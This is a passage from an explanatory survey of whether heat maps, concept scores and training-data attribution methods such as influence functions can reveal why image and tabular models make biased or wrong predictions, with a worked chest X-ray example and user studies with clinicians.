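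The remaining method ranks training images by their influence on an output. When a biased model was given a test image with the planted feature, more of the top-ranked training images also had the feature, which would help someone who knew to look for it. But a common check on such rankings counts how many of the top images belong to the same class as the test image. The biased models scored better on this check than the normal ones, so it could reassure a developer who didn't suspect the bias.

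Software can propose the concepts, which might remove the need to suspect a bias first. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. A later paper, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), planted static noise in electrocardiograms. Grouping the explanations of many recordings put the affected ones together, but the group did not stand out as unusual, perhaps because half of the recordings eligible for the noise had received it. Comparing what the network's internal units responded to was more successful, and revealed an odd group of units that focused on the noise.

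### Maps that highlight a watermark either way

The false alarms may have a simple cause. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had one, and in the third, none did.

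Using the watermark helps a network only in the first version, and the networks trained on that version did use the watermark. They scored 0.92 on similar pictures but 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was unrelated to the animal. Networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both sets of pictures.

The watermark stood out in the attribution maps for all three groups, even for networks trained without watermarks. If the maps mainly reflected what a network had learned, it should have stood out far more for the first group. Across five attribution methods, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave to that area. Whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained 3% at most. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar-looking maps.

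The result from Clark and colleagues casts doubt on how much attribution helped Lapuschkin and colleagues find the watermark that a classifier of horses and cars relied on. Clark and colleagues used one of the same methods with the same settings. Their result shows that the map would probably have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had ignored it, but not that the classifier did ignore it. The 2020 result on birds and dogs had no comparison with a network that ignored the background, so it may be open to the same doubt.

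However, Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the scores, so their measure treats a watermark that counts towards "dog" the same as one that counts towards "cat". Maps that kept the signs might distinguish the three groups better.

### Warned and unwarned users

Similarity scores do not measure what a person would conclude from an explanation, so in the 2022 study Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants that the classifier might rely on spurious features. The table gives the median ratings on the same scale from 1 to 5.

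| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Biased model, no warning | Biased model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group rejected the biased model without being warned, and only the people who saw concept scores rejected it after a warning. This is probably because a concept score for the planted feature gives its name, whereas people looking at a map have to recognise the feature themselves.

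The medians also allow a more favorable reading, because the explanations do seem to have conveyed something. Even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores rated the biased model one point below the sound one, whereas people who saw only predictions rated the two equally. The warning did not widen this gap. For concept scores, it lowered both ratings by a point, so some of the apparent detection may be general distrust. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so a one-point difference is weak evidence.

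### Information that people cannot see

A reply to the 2022 study came in the same year. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that its measures are hard to interpret and do not allow comparisons between kinds of explanation. In one of their tests, made-up heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, while ideal maps scored 1. (Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the measure apparently depends a lot on how the maps are prepared.)

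Cardozo and colleagues ask instead whether a model's bias could be detected automatically from its explanations. For each of three planted features (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 biased and 100 unbiased models to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict whether an explanation came from a biased model. They tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would be right half the time.

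| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (Integrated Gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The ranges cover the three planted features. The classifier was almost always right on heat maps of the three-dimensional shapes, even when the image lacked the planted feature and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the bias in those maps. Learning to use the feature had apparently changed how the network responded to unrelated images.

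According to the paper's subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, but "unknown" has a narrow meaning here. The second classifier was trained on explanations from 140 models, each labeled by whether the model relied on this feature. Someone who suspected nothing could not have produced those labels. So the experiment does not contradict Adebayo and colleagues' finding about people. At least for simple shapes, it does rule out one possible reason for that finding, which is that the explanations contain no trace of the bias.

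### Single decisions about income and credit

All of this concerns whether a model is biased in general, but a person who received a wrong output wants to know about one decision, which can be harder to judge. *On Detecting Biased Predictions with Post-hoc Explanation Methods* (Ruggeri, Dethise and Canini, 2023) examines both questions on two standard datasets, one for predicting whether people earn more than $50,000 and one for predicting whether they are a good credit risk. Both datasets were already skewed by sex, and nobody had planted a bias in them. The researchers counted a prediction as biased if it changed when they switched the person's recorded sex (and "wife" to "husband", or the reverse).

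The explanations were useful for understanding the model as a whole. In LIME's scores, being male counted towards a high income and being female counted against it. SHAP's scores for men all pointed towards a high income, while those for women pointed both ways, which Ruggeri and colleagues read as a sign that the model favoured men more than it penalised women. Comparing models also showed that deleting the column for sex did not remove the bias, because the model could infer sex from entries such as "husband".

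The results were worse for single decisions. The swap changed 386 income predictions and 28 credit predictions. Neither LIME's scores nor the output of Anchors, a method that lists the features most responsible for a prediction, could separate these cases from the rest. SHAP's scores could pick out at least some of them, which is an exception to the paper's general warning about individual cases. But the paper supports this with a scatter plot rather than a detection rate, and in the income data the sign was an unusually large score for hours worked per week. A woman who saw only her own explanation would be unlikely to see this as evidence that the model had treated her differently because of her sex. Ruggeri and colleagues saw the pattern only when they plotted many cases whose status they already knew from the swap.

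Ruggeri and colleagues also tried a second definition, under which a prediction is biased if the model treats similar people differently. None of the three methods could identify biased predictions under this definition. This test is less informative, because the researchers defined similarity partly by LIME's own scores and found at most 44 biased predictions in any group.

The income model with the best combination of accuracy and overall fairness was trained on equal numbers of men and women, with the same share of high earners in each group. Yet swapping male and female changed 1,486 of its predictions, almost four times as many as for the original model. A person's prediction can therefore depend on sex even if the model treats men and women alike on average.

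### Clinicians and a model that looked at bones

The most realistic test, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, involved doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the researchers planted the bias. For example, they presented one model's output to the clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia, but the model had learned to predict age from chest X-rays, so it rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted bones, whose density falls with age, instead of the lungs.

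The 457 clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They first assessed two patients without a model, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six more with a model's predictions, which came from a standard model for three patients and a biased model for the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

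| Predictions | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With biased predictions, the heat maps made a difference of 2.3 points before rounding (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which was not statistically significant. The trial does not show that the maps were useless, because they may have prevented more than half of the loss. They may also have made it slightly worse, and they very probably did not prevent all of it.

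Jabbour and colleagues had expected more from the explanations. She told The Hospitalist that they had chosen ones they considered obvious, with the model "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the illness. According to the university, she thinks clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

The example of age shows how much a clinician has to infer. The map highlights a collarbone but does not indicate age. To find the bias, the clinician has to work out that the model is responding to the bone's density rather than its position or shape, that low density indicates old age, and that the model has treated old age as a sign of pneumonia. The clinician might instead suppose that the map is imprecise, or that the model has detected something in the bone that people overlook.

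A clinician who distrusts the heat map still doesn't learn the right diagnosis from it. A model that detects age will be right about some patients, because some people over 80 do have pneumonia. The clinician can only set the prediction aside and rely on their own judgement, which was right about 73% of the time. Unlike people in the dog-breed study, clinicians could not easily reject a bad model by looking at its answers. Without heat maps, they lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing illnesses that the patients did not have.

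The study was limited because it was an online survey, its participants were younger than average, and each of them saw only three biased predictions. A doctor who used the same model for months might notice that it kept predicting pneumonia in very old patients.

### Later trials

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mixed results on whether explanations help, partly because they test different things. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The additional gain from the maps was not significant.

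*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a more favourable result by Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists using a model to look for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they were shown heat maps as well. The maps also helped them tell the model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. According to the essay, such maps can be valuable even though they cannot reliably reveal that a model uses a spurious feature.

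The two positions are compatible. If a map marks a spot on the lung, a radiologist can judge whether the spot is a lesion without a theory of how the model works, which helps to catch ordinary mistakes. This would help less with patient A, because the model missed a sign that was present rather than wrongly picking out a lesion, and it missed the sign because the X-ray had no tag.

Explanations can also make a classifier's decisions harder to predict. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments with 1,150 people, including one on a biased classifier of wolves and huskies. Participants studied examples of a classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predicted its decisions on other images. Those given uninformative explanations predicted less accurately than those given none.

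In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested explanations that were accurate but irrelevant. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time. The 83 participants each saw eight candidates. Some saw only the candidate's profile and the prediction, some also saw the model's accuracy, and some saw additional charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates with their real exam results.

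Participants who saw all the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and they trusted it more than did those who saw the least. Of the 28 people with the least information, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out the rule. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature scores, which would have shown that only race and gender counted, so the study is not evidence against attribution methods. It shows that adding true information can make a crude bias harder to notice, even when participants can see every candidate's race and gender.

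Warnings about AI errors seem to help, but only partly. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified images of fictitious tissue samples with advice from a simulated AI that made systematic errors. People who read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong followed the bad advice less than people who read that 80% were correct. They were also less likely to repeat the AI's errors when they later worked alone. A general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to repeat them. But in the last of the three experiments, people who had received both the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who had worked without the AI, even though most participants could do the task well unaided. The experiments did not test heat maps or similar explanations, so they don't show whether a warning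 would have helped Jabbour's clinicians read theirs.

### Choosing what to look at

The explanations that exposed a planted bias mostly did so when it was something a person can see and name, such as the tag, the stripes or the bamboo. Almost every method missed the blur, and a natural bias may well be more like the blur. If the X-rays of diseased patients came from a slightly less sharp scanner, the model could use that difference just as it uses the tag, but a heat map would have nothing in particular to highlight.

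Whether an explanation exposed a bias also depended on whether someone already suspected it. Concept scores can only test the concepts that the user supplies, and the flip test on income data worked because Ruggeri and colleagues knew to change the recorded sex. Such a suspicion can come from outside the explanation, for instance from a radiographer who knows which hospitals use tags.

Once a feature is suspected, how much an explanation can reveal depends on the choice of test cases. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions for images that contain the suspected feature, and for the class that the feature predicts. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding spurious features in text classifiers, narrows the choice further, to training cases in which the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. It compares how often the model predicts the cue's label in those cases and in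 cases without the cue. In the X-ray example, the cases that contradict the cue are the 250 healthy patients with a tag. The model calls all of them diseased but none of the untagged patients, and this comparison doesn't require a heat map.

An investigation of patient A's complaint would naturally start with A's own X-ray, but it has no tag, and Adebayo and colleagues got no usable warning from maps of untagged X-rays. The output to be explained is also "healthy", which is not the class that a tag predicts. A tagged X-ray of a healthy patient is more likely to make a developer think of tags, although a map might highlight the tag even if the model ignored it. The developer could then test whether tags affect the output for A's X-ray.

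## Can a wrong output be traced to the training examples behind it?

Patient A's X-ray has no tag, so a heat map of it cannot show one, but 5,000 of the training images do have a tag. Training data attribution scores training examples instead of parts of the input, so it might reveal a cause that is missing from A's X-ray.

### From leaving one example out to a formula

The most direct score comes from leave-one-out retraining. Developers remove one training example, train the model again in the same way, and check how the loss has changed on the case they want to explain. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, define the exact influence of a training example on a test case as

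(loss on the test case after training without the example) − (loss on the test case after training on everything)

A higher loss without the example means that the example helped the model with this case, and a lower loss means that it hurt. Scoring the whole X-ray collection this way would require training the model 10,000 times, and the random differences between training runs could easily be larger than the effect of one image.

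Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from classical statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. In the average loss over n training examples, each example has a share of 1/n. Removing an example cuts its share to zero, but one can also imagine changing the share by a tiny amount. The best network weights would then shift slightly, and the loss on the test case would shift with them. The influence function is the rate of this change:

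I(zᵢ, z_t) = −∇ℓ(z_t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(zᵢ)

where zᵢ is the training example and z_t the test case, each with its label. The term on the right, ∇ℓ(zᵢ), is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It gives the direction in which the example pulls on every weight in the network. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. Its inverse turns the pull into an actual movement, which is large where the training loss is nearly flat and small where the other examples hold the weights in place. The term on the left, ∇ℓ(z_t), converts the movement into a change in the loss on the test case. The minus sign is there because training moves weights against the gradient. A positive value means that giving the example a larger share would make the model worse on this case, and multiplying by −1/n gives an estimate of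 the leave-one-out score.

The derivation assumes that training ran until the weights settled at a minimum, which *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) calls unrealistic in practice. Software also has to approximate the Hessian, which has 100 trillion entries for a network with ten million weights.

### Cheaper scores and random subsets

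Gradient similarity leaves the Hessian out. Bacha and George use the cosine of the angle between the two gradients,

S(zᵢ, z_t) = cos(∇ℓ(zᵢ), ∇ℓ(z_t))

which is 1 if a training step on zᵢ would push the weights in the same direction as a step on z_t, and −1 if it would push them in the opposite direction. When they tried influence functions, the top-ranked images were often odd ones that the network fitted badly, and earlier researchers had found that such images tend to rank highly for many different test cases. The cosine ignores the length of the gradients, which is large for badly fitted images, and it returned images that resembled the test image. Resemblance makes an explanation easier to accept, but it isn't evidence of cause. A mislabelled X-ray that looks nothing like A's might have contributed more to the error.

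TracIn, a related method, adds up products of the two gradients at several checkpoints saved during training, so it partly accounts for how the network reached its final state. However, Nematov and colleagues found it highly susceptible to outliers.

Nematov and colleagues describe another approach, called datamodels, which trains a model on each of many random subsets of the training data instead of retraining once per example. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the output for one test case from which examples were in the subset. An example's weight in this sum is its score. The method works for any kind of model, but it needs very many training runs, and its scores describe what models of this type tend to do. Nematov and colleagues found that it did poorly on ambiguous cases, where such models disagree. A patient could not learn from these scores that an error came partly from the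 random numbers in one training run.

Representer points give an exact answer to a narrower question. The last layer of a network turns a list of features f into a score for each class. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved that if training has reached a point where the gradient is zero, and if the loss includes a penalty λ on the squared size of the last layer's weights, the score for any class is a sum over the n training examples:

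score(x_t) = Σᵢ αᵢ · (fᵢ · f_t), with αᵢ = −(1/2λn) · ∂L/∂score(xᵢ)

The product fᵢ · f_t measures how similar the two inputs are in the network's own features. The factor αᵢ measures how strongly the training example affects the score for that class. It is positive for images with that class as their label and negative for the others, and it is largest in magnitude for images that the network fits badly. Yeh and colleagues call training images with positive values excitatory and those with negative values inhibitory. Adjusting the last layer took them about seven seconds. After that, computing the values for a test photograph took a tenth of a second, compared with more than four minutes for influence functions. Because the sum treats the features as fixed, it cannot show which training images led the network to develop features for antlers or corner tags.

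### An antelope called a deer

Yeh and colleagues used their method on a network that recognised animals in photographs with over 90% accuracy. It misclassified 15 of 181 test pictures of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory for the class "antelope". Each of the four showed antelopes with another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, but the label named only the other animal.

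According to Yeh and colleagues, these labels taught the network to lower its antelope score when small antelopes appeared beside something large. They suggest allowing several labels per picture, or removing such pictures from the training set. The network made similar mistakes on its training data, where it misclassified 8 of 863 antelopes, 6 of them as deer.

This explanation is better than most because it identifies a fault in the data that people can check, and because the same images turn up for a whole group of errors. But it only explains why the antelope score was low, not why the network chose deer, since training on a picture labelled "elephant" doesn't teach it to answer "deer". A large negative value also doesn't prove that the four images caused the errors. To test that, someone would have to correct their labels, retrain the network, and check whether it classifies the 12 antelopes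 correctly.

### The smallest set that would change an output

A ranking of training examples does not show whether removing the top ones would have changed the output. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) looks for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a given output. Trying every set is impossible, so the paper uses influence functions to estimate how removing examples would change the predicted probability, rather than the loss.

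Their basic algorithm estimates how much the probability would change if each example were absent. It sorts the examples by how far their removal would push the probability towards the other label, then adds up the estimated changes from the top of the list until the probability would cross the threshold, usually 50%. If the list runs out first, the search fails. An improved version then updates the model's weights as if the set of examples it found had been removed, recalculates the estimates, and looks for a smaller set inside the first one. It repeats this until it finds nothing smaller, which took 2.3 passes on average.

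Yang and colleagues tested the method on five text tasks. They used logistic regression models, which add up weighted inputs. The inputs were either word counts or features from the language model BERT. For the improved version of the method, the table gives the results with word counts first, then those with BERT features.

| Task | Found a set | Output flipped after retraining | Average size of set |
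|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78%, 79% | 78%, 72% | 151, 303 |
| Student essays | 12%, 9% | 11%, 8% | 134, 135 |
| Emotions | 91%, 83% | 91%, 71% | 345, 327 |
| Hate speech | 67%, 53% | 60%, 44% | 415, 239 |
| Tweets | 99%, 90% | 91%, 68% | 177, 569 |

The percentages are shares of all test cases. The estimates were usually right with word counts but less dependable with BERT features, where about a quarter of the sets for tweets failed to flip the output. A small set was enough to flip some outputs even though the model was confident, so the size of the set provides information that the predicted probability doesn't.

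In one case the set contained a single example. The model had classified a favourable film review as negative. The review praised the film for rising above a plot about sex, drugs and show tunes, and the example to remove was a negative review that complained of a mixture of sex, psychology, drugs and philosophy. Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use such sets to contest a decision. For instance, a student whose essay got a poor grade from a machine could argue that the examples in the set should not have counted.

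But the negative film review was correctly labelled and was a good example of a negative review. Its only fault was that it shared a few words with a favourable one. Someone who wants to exclude an example needs a reason beyond that excluding it would help. Yang and colleagues also point out that several sets may each be enough to flip the same output, in which case none of them is the only cause.

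Tailor and colleagues explain that adding up the scores of single examples ignores interactions between them, so near-duplicates are counted several times. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) adds that some examples reinforce each other while others mask each other's effects, and that influence functions remain inaccurate for sets and for examples with extreme influence. The five mislabelled cars that made a classifier call a new car an animal masked each other's effects, since correcting any one of them did not change the output.

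### Removing images or adding them

For patient A, one can work out the effect of the training images by hand. The odds that an untagged X-ray with the disease sign comes from a diseased patient are

9 × (untagged diseased images) ÷ (untagged healthy images) = 9 × 250 ÷ 4,750 ≈ 0.47

The factor of 9 measures how reliable the sign is. Suppose it stays fixed because any images the developers add or remove show the sign as often as other images with the same label. The model outputs "diseased" for patient A once the odds of disease pass 1. For patient B, who lacks the sign, the model divides by 9 instead of multiplying.

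| Change to the training data | Images needed for patient A | Images needed for patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove healthy untagged images | 2,501 of 4,750 | 4,723 of 4,750 |
| Add diseased untagged images | 278 | 42,501 |

Adding or removing a single training image barely changes A's estimated chance of disease. Removing one healthy untagged image raises it from 32.143% to 32.147%. Adding one diseased untagged image raises it by 0.09 percentage points, 19 times as much. In a ranking of the images that lowered A's estimate the most, 4,750 correctly labelled X-rays of healthy people would therefore tie for first.

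A search for the smallest set would not keep the sign's reliability fixed. If the model learns a separate answer for each combination of tag and sign, removing 251 of the 475 healthy untagged images that show the sign is enough to change the output. This set is much smaller, but it explains the error less well. Healthy patients do sometimes show the sign, and removing their images would make it look more reliable than it is, so Patient A could hardly demand their removal.

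Removing nearly all the healthy untagged images from the training data can also flip Patient B's output, even though B's result would still have been wrong if the data had been collected without bias. So finding a set of examples whose removal flips an output doesn't show that biased data caused the error.

The output for A was wrong because the collection had too few diseased patients without a tag. This shortage is hard to see from scores on existing examples. The 250 untagged diseased patients in the collection would get the highest scores for helping A. An expert might conclude that adding more of them would help further, but to most people a list of helpful examples looks like the part of the data that has no problem. If the collection had contained no such patients, there would have been none to score.

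Influence functions can help choose new training data from candidates already gathered. *How to Achieve Higher Accuracy with Less Training Points?* (2025) uses them to decide which examples to add to a training set to improve test accuracy. A hospital could score a batch of new X-rays this way, but it would first have to suspect that untagged diseased patients were missing from its training data and collect X-rays from some of them.

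### Which part of a training image?

Identifying an influential training image does not show which part of it influenced the network. Bacha and George therefore combine attribution to training examples with attribution to pixels in a method they call training feature attribution. They calculate the gradient similarity between a training image and the test case, then measure how much a slight change to each pixel of the training image would affect this score. The result is a heat map over the training image.

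They first work through a case that has an exact solution. The true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, and the model is a ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum but penalises large weights. x₂ is zero in every training example except (0, c), which has the correct value c and is the only evidence about x₂. For a new case (0, t), the model outputs t · c²/(c² + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The exact calculation attributes this whole output to the training example (0, c), and within that example to x₂.

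The same case also shows a limit of such explanations. With c = 2, λ = 1 and t = 3, the model outputs 2.4, but the right answer is 3. The attribution correctly traces the 2.4 to its source, but the missing 0.6 comes from a lack of data, as with patient A. There was only one such example, and with ten copies of it the output would have been 2.93.

To test the method on real images, Bacha and George trained a small network on photographs from ten categories and held back a tenth of the training set. For each of 50 test images, they picked the 20 held-back images with the highest similarity. They kept only the top-scoring pixels of each, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network for one more step on the result. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the top 20% of pixels, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. The difference remained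 significant when they kept up to 60% of the pixels.

The maps do find pixels that matter to the test case. But the test used one extra step with images the finished network had never trained on, so it doesn't show that similar pixels shaped the network during its original training, which is what someone asking about an error wants to know.

Bacha and George also describe a sheep that a network classified as a dog. The two most harmful training images were a dalmatian, which looked like the sheep, and a picture that contained both a dog and a sheep. In the second image, the map highlighted the dog. This case is much like the antelopes beside elephants, except that the map also shows which animal mattered.

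The paper's other example is close to patient A's. The training pictures of sheep had a red square in the corner and those of cows did not, and the network then often mistook sheep without a square for cows. In one such picture, Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an input that support a class, mostly marked the sheep itself, since there was no square to mark. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and their Grad-CAM maps were concentrated on the square. In the calculation for patient A, the tagged images have no effect because the ideal learner counts untagged images separately. A neural network uses the same weights for both, so a search of its training data may still lead to the tag.

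This result calls for some caution because attribution maps can highlight a watermark even when the network does not use it. In a further experiment, Bacha and George varied the share of dog pictures with a patch from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the network classified more patched ships as dogs, and the maps on the most harmful training images highlighted the patch more. Some of this increase in highlighting is expected because more of those dog pictures had a patch. A stronger test would include a network trained on images where the patch was equally common in every class.

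### Groups of examples that people can describe

When hundreds of training examples together cause a wrong output, a description of what they share may be more useful than a list of them. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) presents Gopher, a system that searches tables for such descriptions. The paper starts with the example of a woman whom a model wrongly predicts to earn less than $50,000. LIME or SHAP would attribute the prediction to her sex and her being unmarried, but would not show which training data led the model to rely on these attributes.

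Gopher needs a measure F of how unfair a model is, such as the difference between the shares of men and women who get a favourable prediction. The causal responsibility of a group S of training examples is the fraction of the unfairness that disappears when the model trains without it:

R(S) = [F(trained on everything) − F(trained without S)] ÷ F(trained on everything)

A value of 0.5 means that removing the group would halve the gap. Removing the entire training set would produce a model that predicts at random and is perfectly fair, so Gopher divides responsibility by the group's share of the data.

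The search starts with single conditions, such as "female" or "aged 45 or over", and drops any that cover less than a set share of the data, typically 5%. It then joins conditions in pairs, and later in longer combinations, but keeps a combination only if its responsibility exceeds that of both parts. The search leaves groups that overlap too much with a better one out of the final list. During the search, Gopher estimates responsibility with a version of influence functions that accounts for some interaction between examples. When a group made up less than a tenth of the data, estimating its responsibility this way was up to 10,000 times faster than retraining.

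On a dataset of 1,000 bank customers, a logistic regression favoured older people. Women aged 45 or over made up 5% of the training data, and retraining without them removed 55.2% of the gap between older and younger people. A group of older men with good credit histories (6.25% of the data) accounted for 35.8% of the gap. Most people in these groups had the label "low risk", so the model learned to link age with reliability. The search cannot determine whether that link is unfair.

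Gopher did less well with a neural network trained on census incomes. Removing the best group it found, 7.89% of the data, closed only 12% of the gap between men and women. The dataset has a known fault: it records the income of the whole household for married people, most of whom are men. Removing everyone who was married, about 47% of the data, would have almost eliminated the gap, but Gopher ranked this group low. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the low ranking to the group's size, but by their own formula it should have scored higher than the 7.89% group. A more likely reason is that the influence estimates greatly understated the true effects for this network, a problem they also report.

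Gopher can also suggest changing a group's records instead of removing them. In the census data, relabelling older divorced, separated or widowed people as married reduced the gap by 13.8%, slightly more than deleting their records did. Such a change makes the records false, so it gives a clue to what the model relies on but does not repair the data.

All these figures concern the gap between groups. Halving that gap could leave the prediction for the woman in the opening example unchanged. To explain her result, one would have to replace F with the output for her alone and rerun the search.

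### Why the methods disagree

Different methods often rank the same training examples differently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that many of these methods estimate different quantities, so disagreement between them doesn't necessarily mean that some are inaccurate. An influence score depends on which behaviour of the model one measures, what one does to the training example, and how the model then responds. The methods above differ on these points.

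| Method | Behaviour measured | Change to the example | Response of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Any chosen output | Remove it | Trains again |
| Influence function | Loss | Increase its share by a tiny amount | Settles at a new minimum nearby |
| Gradient similarity | Loss | Increase its share | Takes one training step |
| TracIn and similar methods | Loss | Increase its share | Effects add up over the course of training |

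To separate differences in the question being asked from errors in the answers, Li and colleagues used a simple classifier of clothing pictures for which they could calculate the true answers. They varied one choice at a time and compared the exact rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Choice that differs | Agreement between exact rankings |
|---|---|
| Loss, or margin over the strongest rival class | 0.75 |
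| Loss, or raw score for the class | 0.41 |
| Removing an example, or slightly increasing its share | 0.98 |
| Removing an example, or greatly increasing its share | 0.77 |
| One training step, or five | 0.96 |
| One training step, or settling at a new minimum | 0.04 |

The last row is the most troubling because it corresponds roughly to the difference between gradient similarity and influence functions. The two rankings were almost unrelated, and they agreed only 52% of the time on whether an example had helped or harmed. Better approximations would not remove this disagreement. The result was much the same for a small neural network (0.06), where the rankings for removing an example and for increasing its share were also nearly unrelated.

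The choice in the first row is between asking why a model gave an output and asking why it gave that output rather than another. Someone with a complaint like patient A's presumably cares about the label and about what would have happened if the developers had trained on other data. That favours the margin as the behaviour and retraining as the response, the combination that takes the most computation.

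The estimates are also inaccurate. When Li and colleagues kept all three choices fixed and compared estimates with exact values, the agreement fell as the change to the model grew. The estimates extend a straight line from the current model, while the true effect follows a curve. For patient A, extending the line on the log-odds scale gives an estimate of 3,550 removals or 187 additions to flip the output, but the true figures are 2,501 and 278. The line is accurate for one image, where the effect is too small to matter, but badly off for the numbers of images that would change the result.

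The choice of behaviour also matters in practice. Li and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% of 45,000 training photographs and used several methods to find them. When TracIn measured the loss on a set of correctly labelled photographs, 54% of the training photographs it ranked in the most suspect tenth were mislabelled. When it measured the raw class score instead, the figure was 83%, and removing that tenth improved the network's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points instead of 1.1. For an influence function, the same switch lowered the figure from 65% to 49%, and measuring the margin gave the best result, 78%. No choice was best for every method, and developers investigating a real error can't check which one works best because they don't have a list of the mislabelled photographs.

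### What developers ask for

Most of this research scores individual training examples by the effect of removing them. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, asked whether potential users want such scores. They interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care and recruitment, none of whom had heard of training data attribution. They then surveyed 31 people who had developed models. Each respondent imagined debugging one wrong output from a bird classifier and one from a credit-scoring model, and could choose how a tool should select the relevant training examples.

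| Kind of explanation | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Effect of adding data that is lacking | 26 |
| Effect of changing labels | 14 |
| Effect of removing a group of examples | 11 |
| Effect of removing a single example | 0 |

No participant wanted to see just one training example, and in almost two thirds of the answers they chose ten, the most the tool allowed. Participants often guessed that the training data were not varied enough and wanted to collect more. The tool could show only existing data, so increasing the share of existing examples served as a substitute for collecting more. Participants had no clear favourite among removing examples, changing their labels and increasing their share, and their choice depended on what they already thought had gone wrong.

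The survey was small, many participants came through the researchers' own contacts, and it asked people to choose options in a mock-up, not to find bugs with them. In the earlier test with dog breeds, people who saw influential training images rated a biased model no lower than a sound one. Still, the preference for missing data fits the calculation for patient A, where the useful answer was 278 X-rays that nobody had collected. Participants also wanted reliable explanations, and worried that changing the data to fix one error might alter the model's behaviour elsewhere. Some doubted that one error was the right place to start, since it may be an instance of a broader problem, and suggested that Nguyen and colleagues' tool should group similar errors before looking for their source.

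## Can comparing many errors reveal the cause of one?

Some of the developers who were asked about training data attribution wanted to group similar errors before looking for their source. Grouping helps because almost any explanation can be made to fit one wrong output, while an explanation for a group of errors predicts where the next ones will occur, which developers can check. Groups of inputs on which a model errs unusually often are called error slices, and the search for them is called slice discovery.

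Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, give the usual definition. A group S is an error slice if

E[ℓ(u) | u ∈ S] − E[ℓ(u)] > τ

where ℓ(u) is the model's error on case u. The first term is the mean error within the group, the second is the mean error over all cases, and τ is a threshold that the developers choose, for example 20 percentage points.

Suppose the developers of the X-ray model apply this to 10,000 new images with the same make-up as the training data.

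| Group | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| No tag | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
| Disease sign visible | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
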